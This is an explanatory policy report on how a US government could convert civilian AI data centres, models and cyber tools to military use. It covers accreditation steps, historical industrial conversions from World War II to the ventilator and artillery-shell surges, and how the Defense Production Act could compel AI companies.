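# Surge Capacity: Converting Civilian AI Infrastructure to Military Use

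## What it means to convert civilian AI to military use

In a war or a serious crisis, a government may want to use private companies' AI chips, data centres and models. Conversion means putting these civilian assets to military use, including the legal, technical and security steps required. Armed forces have long planned for the general problem of drawing on civilian resources. US doctrine treats mobilisation as assembling and organising national resources for war or other emergencies, and *Joint Mobilization Planning* (2010) counts surging the industrial base as part of it.

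Much commercial AI already has military uses. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, describes a spectrum. At the civilian end are commercial cloud services that also support military systems. Further along, militaries adapt commercial language models for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. Even drone targeting software, at the military end, could be used to monitor remote oil and gas sites. Conversion therefore seldom starts from nothing, and the amount of work left to do depends heavily on the kind of asset.

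### Compute, models and cyber tools

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of these models, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A data centre is a fixed site with fences, guards, a grid connection and paying customers, so a military that wants to use it must send people or data to it. Its fixed location also makes it a target. DefenseScoop reported on 3 March 2026 that drones had hit three facilities of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. This was probably the first publicly confirmed combat hit on a very large data centre run by a US company.

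Governments cannot quickly make more compute. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that an AI data centre in the United States takes about 24 months on average from project approval to running chips. New factories for advanced chips take two to four years and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In a crisis that lasts weeks or months, the supply is therefore more or less limited to existing chips, which are already in use. Renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in May 2026 than it had several years earlier. Prices usually fall as hardware ages, so the increase suggests that few H100s sat idle. The United States does have a large share of the existing supply, with almost three-quarters of the world's advanced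 AI computing clusters as of May 2025, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate.

It also matters whether the chips are training models or running them. Training a model means feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, until its outputs improve. For a leading model, this takes thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months. Running a model means applying its weights, unchanged, to new requests, such as a question or a satellite image. One copy can run on a small group of chips, and a military can spread many copies over many sites. An army therefore needs a large block of compute in one place to train its own new model, but not to let more analysts use an existing one. Many chips can do either job, and the building doesn't have to change when they switch.

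A trained model is a set of files containing its weights. Anyone who has these files can run and alter the model, and copying them costs very little. A company can therefore hand over a copy and go on serving its customers as before, which it could not do if it handed over a data centre. The time needed to convert a model goes into getting permission, moving the files safely and finding chips to run them on. Permission is mostly unnecessary for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

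Cyber tools may need the least change of all. A program that searches code for exploitable flaws works the same way whether its user wants to repair their own code or attack an enemy's. In a letter to the leaders of Congress, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that each new generation of models had sharply increased the ability both to threaten critical infrastructure and to help defend it. Lehane was asking for public spending on compute, which would benefit OpenAI, but the observation that the models help both attackers and defenders does not depend on that request. Converting such a tool can be as simple as choosing a new target, although someone still has to authorise the attack and find a way into the target's network.

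### The five steps

Every conversion passes through the same chain, even if one step takes an afternoon and another most of a year.

1. Legal authority or a contract. Either the owner agrees to supply the asset or the government compels the owner to.
2. Physical access. Staff and cables have to reach the machines, or the weights have to reach machines that the military controls.
3. Security accreditation, which is official approval for a facility or system to handle information at a given level of secrecy.
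4. Adaptation of the model. Engineers may fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further to change how it behaves, and test it on military tasks. Some uses need hardly any of this.
5. Integration with military data and staff. A model that cannot see current intelligence is of limited use to an intelligence officer, and somebody with the right clearance has to connect it, maintain it and judge its output.

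Recruiting the necessary people can take as long as securing the machines. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* warns that the US government typically takes months to hire and lacks the means to bring in outside AI experts and give them security clearances quickly enough in a crisis.

Governments keep secret information on classified networks. The two main American ones are SIPRNet, for information up to Secret, and JWICS, for Top Secret. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes both as physically and logically separate from the commercial internet. A model on a company's ordinary servers cannot read a document on SIPRNet, so someone has to put a copy of the model inside the network.

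The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) sorts cloud computing by Impact Level, which reflects how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss or corruption could do. DISA, the Pentagon's network agency, sets out the rules in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, with stricter protection at 5. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret and places different kinds of demands on a commercial data centre. The provider must use dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work, and must keep it physically separate from customers outside the federal government. DISA expects the result to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial service,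 so conversion changes the building, the connections and the other tenants but leaves the technology almost unchanged.

Level 7 is a looser term. DISA's guide stops at Secret and does not define it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* says it supports highly restricted data. The Pentagon used the label in May 2026, when it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on Level 6 and 7 networks.

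DISA approves individual cloud services, rather than whole companies or buildings. If a software company offers its product on another company's approved cloud, the product inherits part of the security case but still needs its own assessment. Some checks also have a minimum length. For example, a National Security Agency evaluation of a cloud company's system for managing encryption keys takes at least three months.

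How long the whole chain takes depends on which steps can overlap. Where one step cannot begin until another has ended, their times add up. Where steps run side by side, the slowest sets the pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contract takes one month, access one, accreditation six, adaptation three and integration one. In single file that makes 12 months. But engineers can adapt the model elsewhere while others open up the site and accredit it, and then the total is

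1 + max(1 + 6, 3) + 1 = 9 months,

where "max" picks the longer of the two parallel branches. Now let a better method cut adaptation from three months to three days. The total is still nine months. Cut accreditation from six months to one instead, and the total falls to five, with adaptation now the slow branch. A company that can adapt its model over a weekend has shown very little about when a soldier could use it.

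One real case gives a rough idea of how long conversion takes. On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer it was going to move to a classified network. An OpenAI representative delivered the weights by hand in May, arriving with armed security and locked metal briefcases, according to a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), dates Venado's move to the secure network to August. On 28 August, the laboratory announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research, but said only that the move had taken place "earlier this year".

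That is about seven months from agreement to announced use, under mostly favourable conditions. The government already owned the machine, OpenAI was willing, and the laboratory had always planned to move Venado to a secure network. Officials might have moved faster in wartime, so seven months is probably best read as a peacetime figure for an easy case. It is weak evidence of how long it would take to convert a commercial data centre running other customers' work.

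### Surge, latent capacity and breakout time

Most military use of commercial AI happens through ordinary purchasing. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO 2025). Ordinary purchasing can also be quick. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for using commercial models on unclassified work, opened 54 days after the launch order, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). On 19 May 2026 Google released a new model to consumers and the Pentagon on the same day. Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the essay, directs defence strategy at Google's public-sector arm and saw the project from the inside, so its enthusiasm should be read with caution. The dates still show how quickly the last steps can happen once a platform exists.

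*The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* (Loidolt, 2026) defines surge as a time-bound increase in production or delivery that stops short of mobilising the whole civilian economy, and notes that official definitions vary. The official definition in force around the 1991 Gulf War was narrower and covered only what "existing facilities and equipment" could do, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Industrial Base at War*. The narrower definition suits AI rather well because new data centres take a long time to build. For AI, surge capacity is the extra output or service that a government can bring into use within a set time after a crisis begins. The definition needs a set time because a one-month estimate would include only chips that are already running, while a three-year estimate could include data centres that nobody has started building.

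A surge in military AI use need not involve any conversion. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US technology policy group, reports that daily use of AI on the Pentagon's Maven Smart System rose by 4,425% during the 2026 war with Iran, to a peak of 20 billion tokens a day (a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one). If the peak marks the top of that rise, use started at around 440 million tokens a day, and this small base partly explains the large percentage. The figure comes from one group and deserves some caution. Still, Maven was already in place before the war, and commanders used it more. Similarly, Loidolt found that decisions made before the war in Ukraine determined which American munitions production could expand after 2022. Ordinary peacetime purchasing settles the contract, access and accreditation before a surge begins.

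Latent capacity is military capability that a state does not have now but could build quickly from civilian assets. The idea comes from nuclear policy. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan asks how quickly governments with different levels of nuclear expertise and technology could develop a weapon if they chose to. Participants in a Wilson Center discussion acknowledged that nuclear latency was hard to measure and could not agree on whether to define it precisely or loosely. Outside observers can see less with AI, because the same chips can switch from a bank's work to an air force's within a day.

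Breakout time is the time from a decision to break a limit until the forbidden capability exists. This term also comes from nuclear policy, where it has more than one meaning. Henderson (2021), in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, separates a legal meaning, in which a state abandons its treaty commitments, from a technical one, in which it gets the capability before diplomacy or force can stop it. The Wisconsin Project explains that in the debate over Iran, breakout time covers only making the fuel for a bomb, not building the weapon. An estimate of AI breakout time should likewise specify its endpoint, because a model may be running on commandeered chips months before it is useful to a commander. The estimate should also consider more than the number of chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with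 limited compute.

### Two kinds of promise

These times matter for promises that states and companies make in peacetime. If states agree by treaty to limit military AI, or to stop building more powerful systems for a while, each would need to detect cheating by the others soon enough to respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that current AI commitments rely on each party checking itself, and argues that military uses need checks by several parties. Inspections would be harder wherever civilian and military computing share a site, because visits to military installations risk exposing unrelated secrets, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes. The time available to respond may also shrink even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that pause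 AI development while their stocks of compute keep growing. In the model, a country that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but 5.74 months after two years of compliance.

The other promise comes from AI companies themselves. Their usage policies set rules on what customers may do with their models, and some restrict military work. Whether such a restriction can hold in a crisis depends partly on the steps above. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for forbidden uses and cut off the customer. Once a copy runs inside a closed government network, the company may see little of what users do with it. A government may also not accept limits stricter than the law's if its contract allows "lawful operational use", the phrase in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* of May 2026.

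## How long past industrial conversions took

There is hardly any record yet of data centres being converted for wartime use, so the best evidence on timing comes from factories. Two well-documented American efforts date from the Second World War and two from this decade. The time from go-ahead to first product ranged from about a month to more than a year, but one new plant had still made nothing usable after several years.

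### Car plants and bombers, 1940 to 1944

In late 1940 the United States was arming itself and Britain but had not entered the war, and the car workers' union wanted to use Detroit's spare capacity. Walter Reuther, one of the union's leaders, told radio listeners that the car industry was working at half its maximum capacity over the year and that the other half could make planes (Reuther, 1940, *Speeches; Aircraft Production*). Philip Murray, who led the wider union federation, said the plan would yield 500 fighters a day after six months' preparation, or about 150,000 a year, according to the Auckland Star (1940). That was ten times what the whole aircraft industry could then build.

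The dispute was mainly about machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. *Plan Too Ambitious?* (Auckland Star, 1941) reported that defence production experts called the plan impractical within days. They doubted that anyone could find enough machine tools, new or old, or enough aluminium, and the government had already assigned car plants to other defence work. A lathe can turn parts for both cars and bombers, but a die that stamps a steel car door cannot form a bomber's wing. The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, supports the sceptics on one point, reporting that the tools, jigs, dies and materials for the 1940 expansion cost more than the new buildings.

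The government never tried Reuther's plan in full, so nobody found out how many tools Detroit could have reused in 1941. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, aircraft production was using only a fraction of the car industry's potential. Car makers had been reluctant to convert, aircraft makers had feared new competitors, and stopping car production abruptly had looked too costly. Civilian car production ended in February 1942.

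Contract terms had caused an earlier delay. In June 1940 Congress cut the permitted profit on military aircraft from 12% of cost to 8%, and manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. The deadlock eased only in October, when Congress replaced the cap with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants over five years. British and French orders had already paid for a large expansion, which brought peak American production forward by as much as a year, according to the official history.

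Ford broke ground on its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, on 18 April 1941, according to the USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. The first B-24 bomber came off the line on 10 September 1942, according to Treml (1987), *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run*. That was nearly 17 months later, rather than the 14 that some local histories give. Production peaked in April 1944, three years after the ground-breaking, when workers built 453 bombers in 468 hours, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

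Making tools and settling designs took the longest. The Army issued eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame*, and later changes sometimes halted production. Design changes were more disruptive under mass production because it depends on expensive tools built for one exact shape.

Willow Run was also a new factory. Much of what people call the conversion of Detroit consisted of car companies running plants that the government had paid for. Chrysler's Dodge division, for example, ran a new engine plant in Chicago with about as much floor space as the entire American aircraft engine industry had at the start of 1941. The car companies contributed their experience of mass production. The plants that did convert tended to be small or to make parts. *Converting Industry*, a wartime government document, lists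 a maker of orange squeezers that switched to gauges and a fishnet mill that switched to camouflage nets.

New plants eventually produced more than converted ones, but they were slow to start. In October 1940 officials expected the whole industry to be able to build 102 heavy bombers a month by June 1942, and Willow Run alone later built more than four times that many a month. Yet by the day of Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised after June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. Existing aircraft factories, enlarged before the war, supplied most of the aircraft in the first year.

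Prewar planning on paper helped very little. Military offices had surveyed some 20,000 industrial plants and assigned about half to particular munitions, but most of these assignments were meaningless by the time the services could legally use them to place orders. The War Department had more faith in "educational orders", small contracts that let a company practise making a military product. Congress did not fund these generously until 1939, and the first money for heavy bomber work at Ford, Chrysler and Hudson came in 1941.

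### The Controlled Materials Plan

By 1942 factories were competing for metal. The government had been using priority ratings to tell suppliers whose orders to fill first. A rating did not limit how much anyone could order, so agencies gave high ratings to more and more of their work. In the summer and autumn of 1942, many production lines closed briefly because materials had stopped arriving.

Suppose mills can make 100 tonnes of steel, and the Army, the Navy and the shipbuilders each place top-rated orders for 60 tonnes. All 180 tonnes on order have the same top priority, so the mills fill whichever orders they reach first, and the country may end up with hulls without engines and tanks without tracks.

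The Controlled Materials Plan replaced this contest with a budget for steel, copper and aluminium, the metals that almost every weapon needed. Fourteen "claimant agencies", including the War and Navy Departments and the Office of Civilian Supply, estimated how much metal their programmes would use. The War Production Board, which oversaw the industrial effort, compared the total with expected supply and gave each agency a quarterly allotment. The agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed shares to subcontractors. In the example above, the Army might get 40 tonnes, the Navy 35 and the shipbuilders 25, and each would cut its programme to fit. The plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943), almost 19 months after Pearl Harbor.

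Historians dispute how much credit the plan deserves. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) summarises most standard accounts as saying that mobilisation began badly because the War Production Board lacked authority and used faulty methods, and that the new plan then fixed these problems. The paper re-examines that account, and the dates give some reason to doubt it. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* reports that nearly all the aircraft factories the country needed were built before the end of 1942, months before the plan began. The plan therefore cannot explain their construction, though it may well have helped to keep them supplied.

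Sources disagree in a similar way about mobilisation as a whole. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* (Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt) describes 1940 to 1944 as the largest expansion of industrial production in US history. But the expansion started from a depressed economy, where idle workers and machines made growth easier, and it involved a good deal of waste. In December 1942 four big new bomber plants were running at 20% of capacity or less. They were still starting up, but the official history blames late deliveries in general on poor management and on shortages of materials and labour, and says that the country had more factory space than it could use. A plant in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and delivered two aircraft before the war ended. Both views seem right to me only if quantity is judged separately from efficiency, since the United States produced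 an enormous amount but did so expensively.

### Ventilators in 2020

In March 2020, hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators. General Motors (GM) had never made one, but it teamed up with Ventec, a small company with a working design. Their executives first spoke on 17 March, and GM had plans to source every part within 72 hours of approaching its suppliers, according to Just Auto's *GM Kokomo plant will ship first 600 ventilators by end of April*. Crews began preparing a plant in Indiana on 25 March, two weeks before the federal contract arrived. The companies delivered their first ventilators about a month after the first call and finished the order for 30,000 in 154 days, General Motors (2020) announced.

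Ford and General Electric had a harder time, although their ventilator was a simpler type. They were to make 50,000 by 13 July, at a time when most ventilator plants made only tens a week, according to ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*. They had made fewer than half by the deadline. Nobody had built the device in such numbers before, and the companies had to find new suppliers for about a third of its parts, according to a Washington Post story in the Press Herald. Getting parts was the slowest step, even though the design existed and the government was paying.

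Britain's effort to build more ventilators shows how much an existing design matters. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020) describes a "ventilator challenge" that drew more than 5,000 initial responses from industry. The government ordered four designs, all based on existing machines. Regulatory approval normally took 18 to 24 months, but the regulator had to complete it in weeks. Officials believed that five new products could also have passed with more time, but they were no longer needed.

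Most of the ventilators arrived too late for the first wave. When British cases peaked in mid-April, the ventilator challenge had supplied about 200. The government passed its target of 30,000 in early August, but by mid-September it had sent hospitals only about 2,150 of the ventilators it had acquired. Demand stayed far below the forecasts. In early March, planners had warned that the health service might need 90,000 beds with ventilators, but around the April peak patients in England occupied 3,880.

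The United States also ordered more ventilators than it needed. Federal officials signed ten contracts for about 198,000 ventilators between 30 March and 28 May, according to HHS OIG's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*. That was roughly double the worst-case need estimated by Dan Adelman, a professor at the University of Chicago. Meanwhile, doctors had learned to treat many patients without ventilators. By mid-August the government had distributed 15,057 and had 95,713 in its stockpile.

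Officials told GAO, Congress's audit agency, that nearly all of the about 181,000 ventilators on priority-rated contracts had arrived by September (*Defense Production Act*, 2020). That is hard to reconcile with the August count unless some 70,000 arrived within weeks. *Feds terminate ventilator contract with Philips Respironics that had drawn criticism* (Varine, 2020) reported that the government was also ending several contracts early at the time. Even the lower count represents a remarkable increase in production, but the emergency had changed by the time the machines were ready.

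### Artillery shells since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 created sudden demand for 155 mm shells, the standard American artillery round. The US Army was making about 14,000 a month and set out to reach 100,000 by October 2025. By March 2026 it had reached 36,000, according to an inspector general's audit covered in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). Output had grown about 2.6-fold in four years.

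An Army official had given a figure of 56,000 a month in February, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The audit's plant-by-plant figures for metal shell bodies do not support a number that high:

| Plant making shell bodies | Planned monthly output | Output in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas (new) | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
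| IMT plant, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |

The figures for the two Pennsylvania plants add up to exactly 36,000, so the audit's total may leave out Canada. Including Canada would bring the total to 46,000, still less than half the goal.

The new plant at Mesquite accounts for the largest part of the shortfall. General Dynamics, which runs it, proposed Turkish equipment that was immediately available and would, in theory, start producing sooner than a conventional line. According to ProPublica, the equipment was designed for an older shell made from a different steel, and the Army ordered three lines without first seeing one make the shell it wanted. The plant opened in May 2024. Presses misshaped nearly every shell, and by August 2025, when the Army halted work on two of the lines, the company had missed eight deadlines. General Dynamics disputes ProPublica's account, but the inspector general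 also found that the plant had made no usable parts.

Tools were thus the slowest step, and a poor choice of tools added more time than it was meant to save. The older plants did better than the new one, although Scranton also fell behind because it had trouble upgrading its equipment. Making metal parts faster would not necessarily produce finished shells faster, because workers still have to fill each shell with explosive. Major General John Reim, who oversaw the Army's ammunition programmes, told Janes that explosives and propellant had replaced metal parts as the main concern. However, the inspector general later found that metal parts were the limit, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026).

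More capacity is coming from a new artillery complex in Iowa, for which the Army awarded a $635 million contract in August 2025 (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). But orders remain a weakness across munitions generally. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking production and funding to requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*). Manufacturers have little reason to build production lines for shells without firm orders.

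### Factories and data centres compared

A data centre avoids the retooling that was the largest cause of delay in making bombers and shells, because its machines already do the required work. That makes it more like the fishnet mill than Willow Run. Airliners are also a close match, since airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet agree in advance to carry troops and cargo in aircraft they already fly.

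The car factories had the advantage of spare capacity. Reuther could point to an industry running at half its capacity, whereas few AI chips appear to sit idle in 2026. A military that wants a lot of compute quickly will probably have to take it from paying customers, much as the government ended civilian car production. This could happen far faster than it did with cars, since an operator can stop a customer's program in minutes.

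Several agencies would then want the same chips, and priority ratings could fail as they did in 1942. If the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the operators of power grids all held top-priority claims, the ratings would not determine who went first, and someone would have to divide up the available computing hours. The Controlled Materials Plan is a reasonable model for that, but unused computing hours, unlike steel, cannot be stored. Quarterly allotments would waste many of them, so a compute budget would need to let agencies lend or return hours from day to day.

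Car plants are a poor comparison when it comes to secrecy. Wartime factories kept secrets, but their machines did not need accreditation before they could be used. The nearest equivalent among these cases is the approval of ventilators, which British regulators shortened from 18 months or more to weeks when the need was urgent and the product was close to one they knew. This is some reason to think a government could speed up accreditation in wartime, especially for a cloud service it already uses for less sensitive work.

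Mesquite shows the risk of hurrying. Congress had removed contracting safeguards to save time, and the Army discovered the faults only after it had paid for the equipment. If hurried accreditation left a data centre badly secured, the fault could be harder to spot than Mesquite's misshapen shells. An intruder might go unnoticed for months while the military relied on the facility.

Converting existing AI infrastructure would not help a government that needs more chips than already exist. Chip factories take years to build, and even with wartime national support, the Willow Run bomber plant needed three years to reach peak production. The record of World War II suggests that enlarging existing plants increases output sooner than building new ones, but even the wartime enlargements had begun well before Pearl Harbor. For the first year or two of a war, a government would have to allocate the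 chips that companies had bought in peacetime.

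## The legal powers to commandeer computing and models in the United States

If the US government wanted to allocate chips that companies already own, it would probably start with the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for purposes as different as missiles and baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On 5 December 2026 the Act was in force, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and courts have hardly tested its broadest powers, so it is unclear how far it applies to AI.

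### The three parts of the Act

Title I, on priorities and allocations, contains the powers to compel companies. The President can use priorities to require a company to accept a defence contract it is capable of performing, and to perform it before its other work. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities by deciding how much each user gets, as the Controlled Materials Plan did with steel. These allocations may carry whatever conditions seem necessary or appropriate for national defence.

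The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that officials routinely use priorities in defence purchasing, including for software and IT services. Allocation is much rarer. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that governments had barely used it since the Korean War. During the pandemic, however, two administrations used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies.

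Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption and hardship for civilian buyers. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argues that a shortage of AI chips could justify these findings. An ordinary priority order does not require them, although Dodge treats them as a condition for any use of Title I.

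Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production for national defence. Dodge thinks AI chips would probably qualify. The President must normally determine that industry would not supply enough of the item without help, and Congress must approve spending above $50 million on a shortfall. Presidents can, and often do, waive both requirements in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall.

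The budget is a tighter limit. The fund behind Title III can carry over no more than $750 million from one year to the next, apart from new appropriations. That amount would buy 25,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings, power or cables. A new AI data centre takes about two years to build, so Title III money spent on construction after a crisis begins would mostly add capacity too late for that crisis.

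Title VII contains the definitions and several separate powers. One lets the government demand information from companies. The government would need this power to find out who owns which chips and how they are being used before it could allocate computing sensibly. President Biden used it in his 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Title VII also lets competing companies plan together under voluntary agreements approved by the government, which give them a defence against antitrust claims.

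### A rated order from issue to delivery

Suppose the Air Force places a priority-rated order with a commercial cloud company to use 2,000 AI chips for 90 days, starting in a month, to search satellite images. The Commerce Department runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which sets the rules for such orders for most industrial goods and services, and lets the Pentagon rate its own orders. The contracting officer includes a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the system's rules.

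The rating is either DO or DX. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated work. A DX order, which the Pentagon reserves for its most urgent programmes, goes ahead of DO orders too.

The cloud company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, although the deadline for some emergency orders can be only hours. It must accept the order unless an exception in the Commerce rules (15 C.F.R. 700.13) applies. It must reject a delivery date that it cannot meet, or that would delay an equal or higher-rated order it has already accepted, and then offer the earliest date it can meet. It cannot reject an order because its data centre is full if the customers filling it have unrated contracts.

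The company may also choose to refuse in these cases:

- The buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The company provides the item or service only for its own use and has filled no outside orders for it in two years.
- The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This ground does not apply to orders from the US government.
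- Filling the order would break another order or rule that Commerce has issued under the same powers.

Commerce can override these optional grounds by directing the company to accept the order, so they protect a company better against an overeager contracting officer than against a determined administration.

Once the company accepts the order, it must move or pause enough unrated work to free 2,000 chips by the delivery date. If it needs extra network switches, it passes the rating on to its own supplier, who must then give that order priority too. The company may not charge the Air Force more than it charges comparable customers. If a bank whose work was paused sues for breach of contract, the company is not liable under section 707 of the Act for damages that result from complying. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

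The legal steps could be finished in days, but a rating does not accredit a company's cloud to hold classified information. If the images are Secret, the Air Force needs a cloud approved for Secret information, and a company without one could reply that it does not perform that service.

### Four demands, from easy to hard

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop limits on military use of its models. Rozenshtein, in his analysis of the threat, argues that the government's case gets weaker as its demands move from something a company already sells towards something new.

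Title I of the Defense Production Act is ordinarily used to put government orders ahead of others, and Rozenshtein treats the authority to do so as well established. The Pentagon would get the same service as other customers, but sooner. A company could dispute the delivery date but probably not the government's right to priority. The more serious objection is that delays could harm other customers. Dodge cites a Government Accountability Office warning that a priority order for scarce chips could hurt a customer such as a maker of lifesaving medical equipment.

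The wording of the Defense Production Act favours the government if it wants to allocate a whole data centre, because the power to allocate extends to "facilities", which the Act defines to include buildings and services connected with their use. Officials might also get the same result through rated orders alone, by placing enough of them to use all of the site's capacity.

The Defense Production Act lets the government direct what a data centre does but not take ownership of it. The original 1950 law included a title on requisitioning property, but Congress let that title lapse in 1953. A president cannot easily take property without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills.

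A company could also invoke the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The counterargument is that the Act is expressly meant to let presidents direct industry, so Congress did authorise some compulsion.

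The exception for services a company provides only for its own use could let an AI developer refuse a rated order for its own training cluster, provided it had rented none of the cluster out for two years. Commerce could override the refusal. Some of the largest clusters might therefore be harder for the government to obtain than ordinary rented cloud computing. A temporary order to devote a commercial site to defence work, at the usual price and during a real war, seems defensible, but an open-ended takeover in peacetime does not.

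Suppose a company sells access to its model on condition that nobody uses it for autonomous weapons, and the government wants the model without that condition. The government can argue that only the contract would change, because the model's weights and capabilities would stay the same. The company can answer that the limits are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell a model without them to anyone.

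Under the Commerce rules, the company may refuse a buyer who rejects its regularly established terms. A usage policy that binds every customer plausibly counts as such a term, though the case is weaker for one written specially for the Pentagon. But Commerce can override the refusal, and the government could instead use the allocation power, which lets the President set conditions. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, said neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government. That seems right as a reading of the text, but a court might be suspicious of such breadth in a power that presidents have so rarely used.

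Winning this argument might also gain the Pentagon less than it expects. Developers train many models to decline certain requests, and removing a contract term does not change the weights, so a model could still refuse a lawful military request.

The government might then order the company to retrain the model to remove its refusals. Its best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, and retraining a model could count as that. Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security also read Title I broadly, believing they could make companies accept contracts for products those companies do not ordinarily make.

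Baker disagrees with those agencies, arguing that Congress had to state such a power clearly and did not. The major questions doctrine also has more force here, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product than an old model on new terms does. Rozenshtein compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that only fills gaps, while the Defense Production Act explicitly grants powers to compel.

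Forced retraining would also raise a free speech problem. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, an order to remove its limits on weapons or surveillance would make the company express values it rejects, which the First Amendment may forbid. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some curation by algorithm is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle goes. It is unclear whether the principle covers training a model. Of the four demands, a company would be most likely to defeat this one in court.

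The government could try to avoid the problem by demanding a copy of the weights and doing the retraining itself, so that no company engineer would have to write anything. But a developer that sells access to its model and never hands over the weights could still argue that the weights are not an item it supplies. The dispute would then again be about what counts as an existing product.

A lawsuit would not necessarily delay the government for long. Bullock expects that a company would comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. Many disputes would never reach court. Baker observes that having a power can give officials enough leverage to settle a matter by consultation without using it, and a company with other government business has many reasons to settle.

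### How the government used the Act in 2026

The main uses of the Act in 2026 concerned energy and munitions, not chips, data centres or models. In April President Trump signed a series of determinations under Title III for energy projects, each of which waived the usual requirements. One declared that capacity to process, store and move natural gas was essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). More gas may eventually help to power data centres, but the determinations give the Pentagon no claim on the chips inside them.

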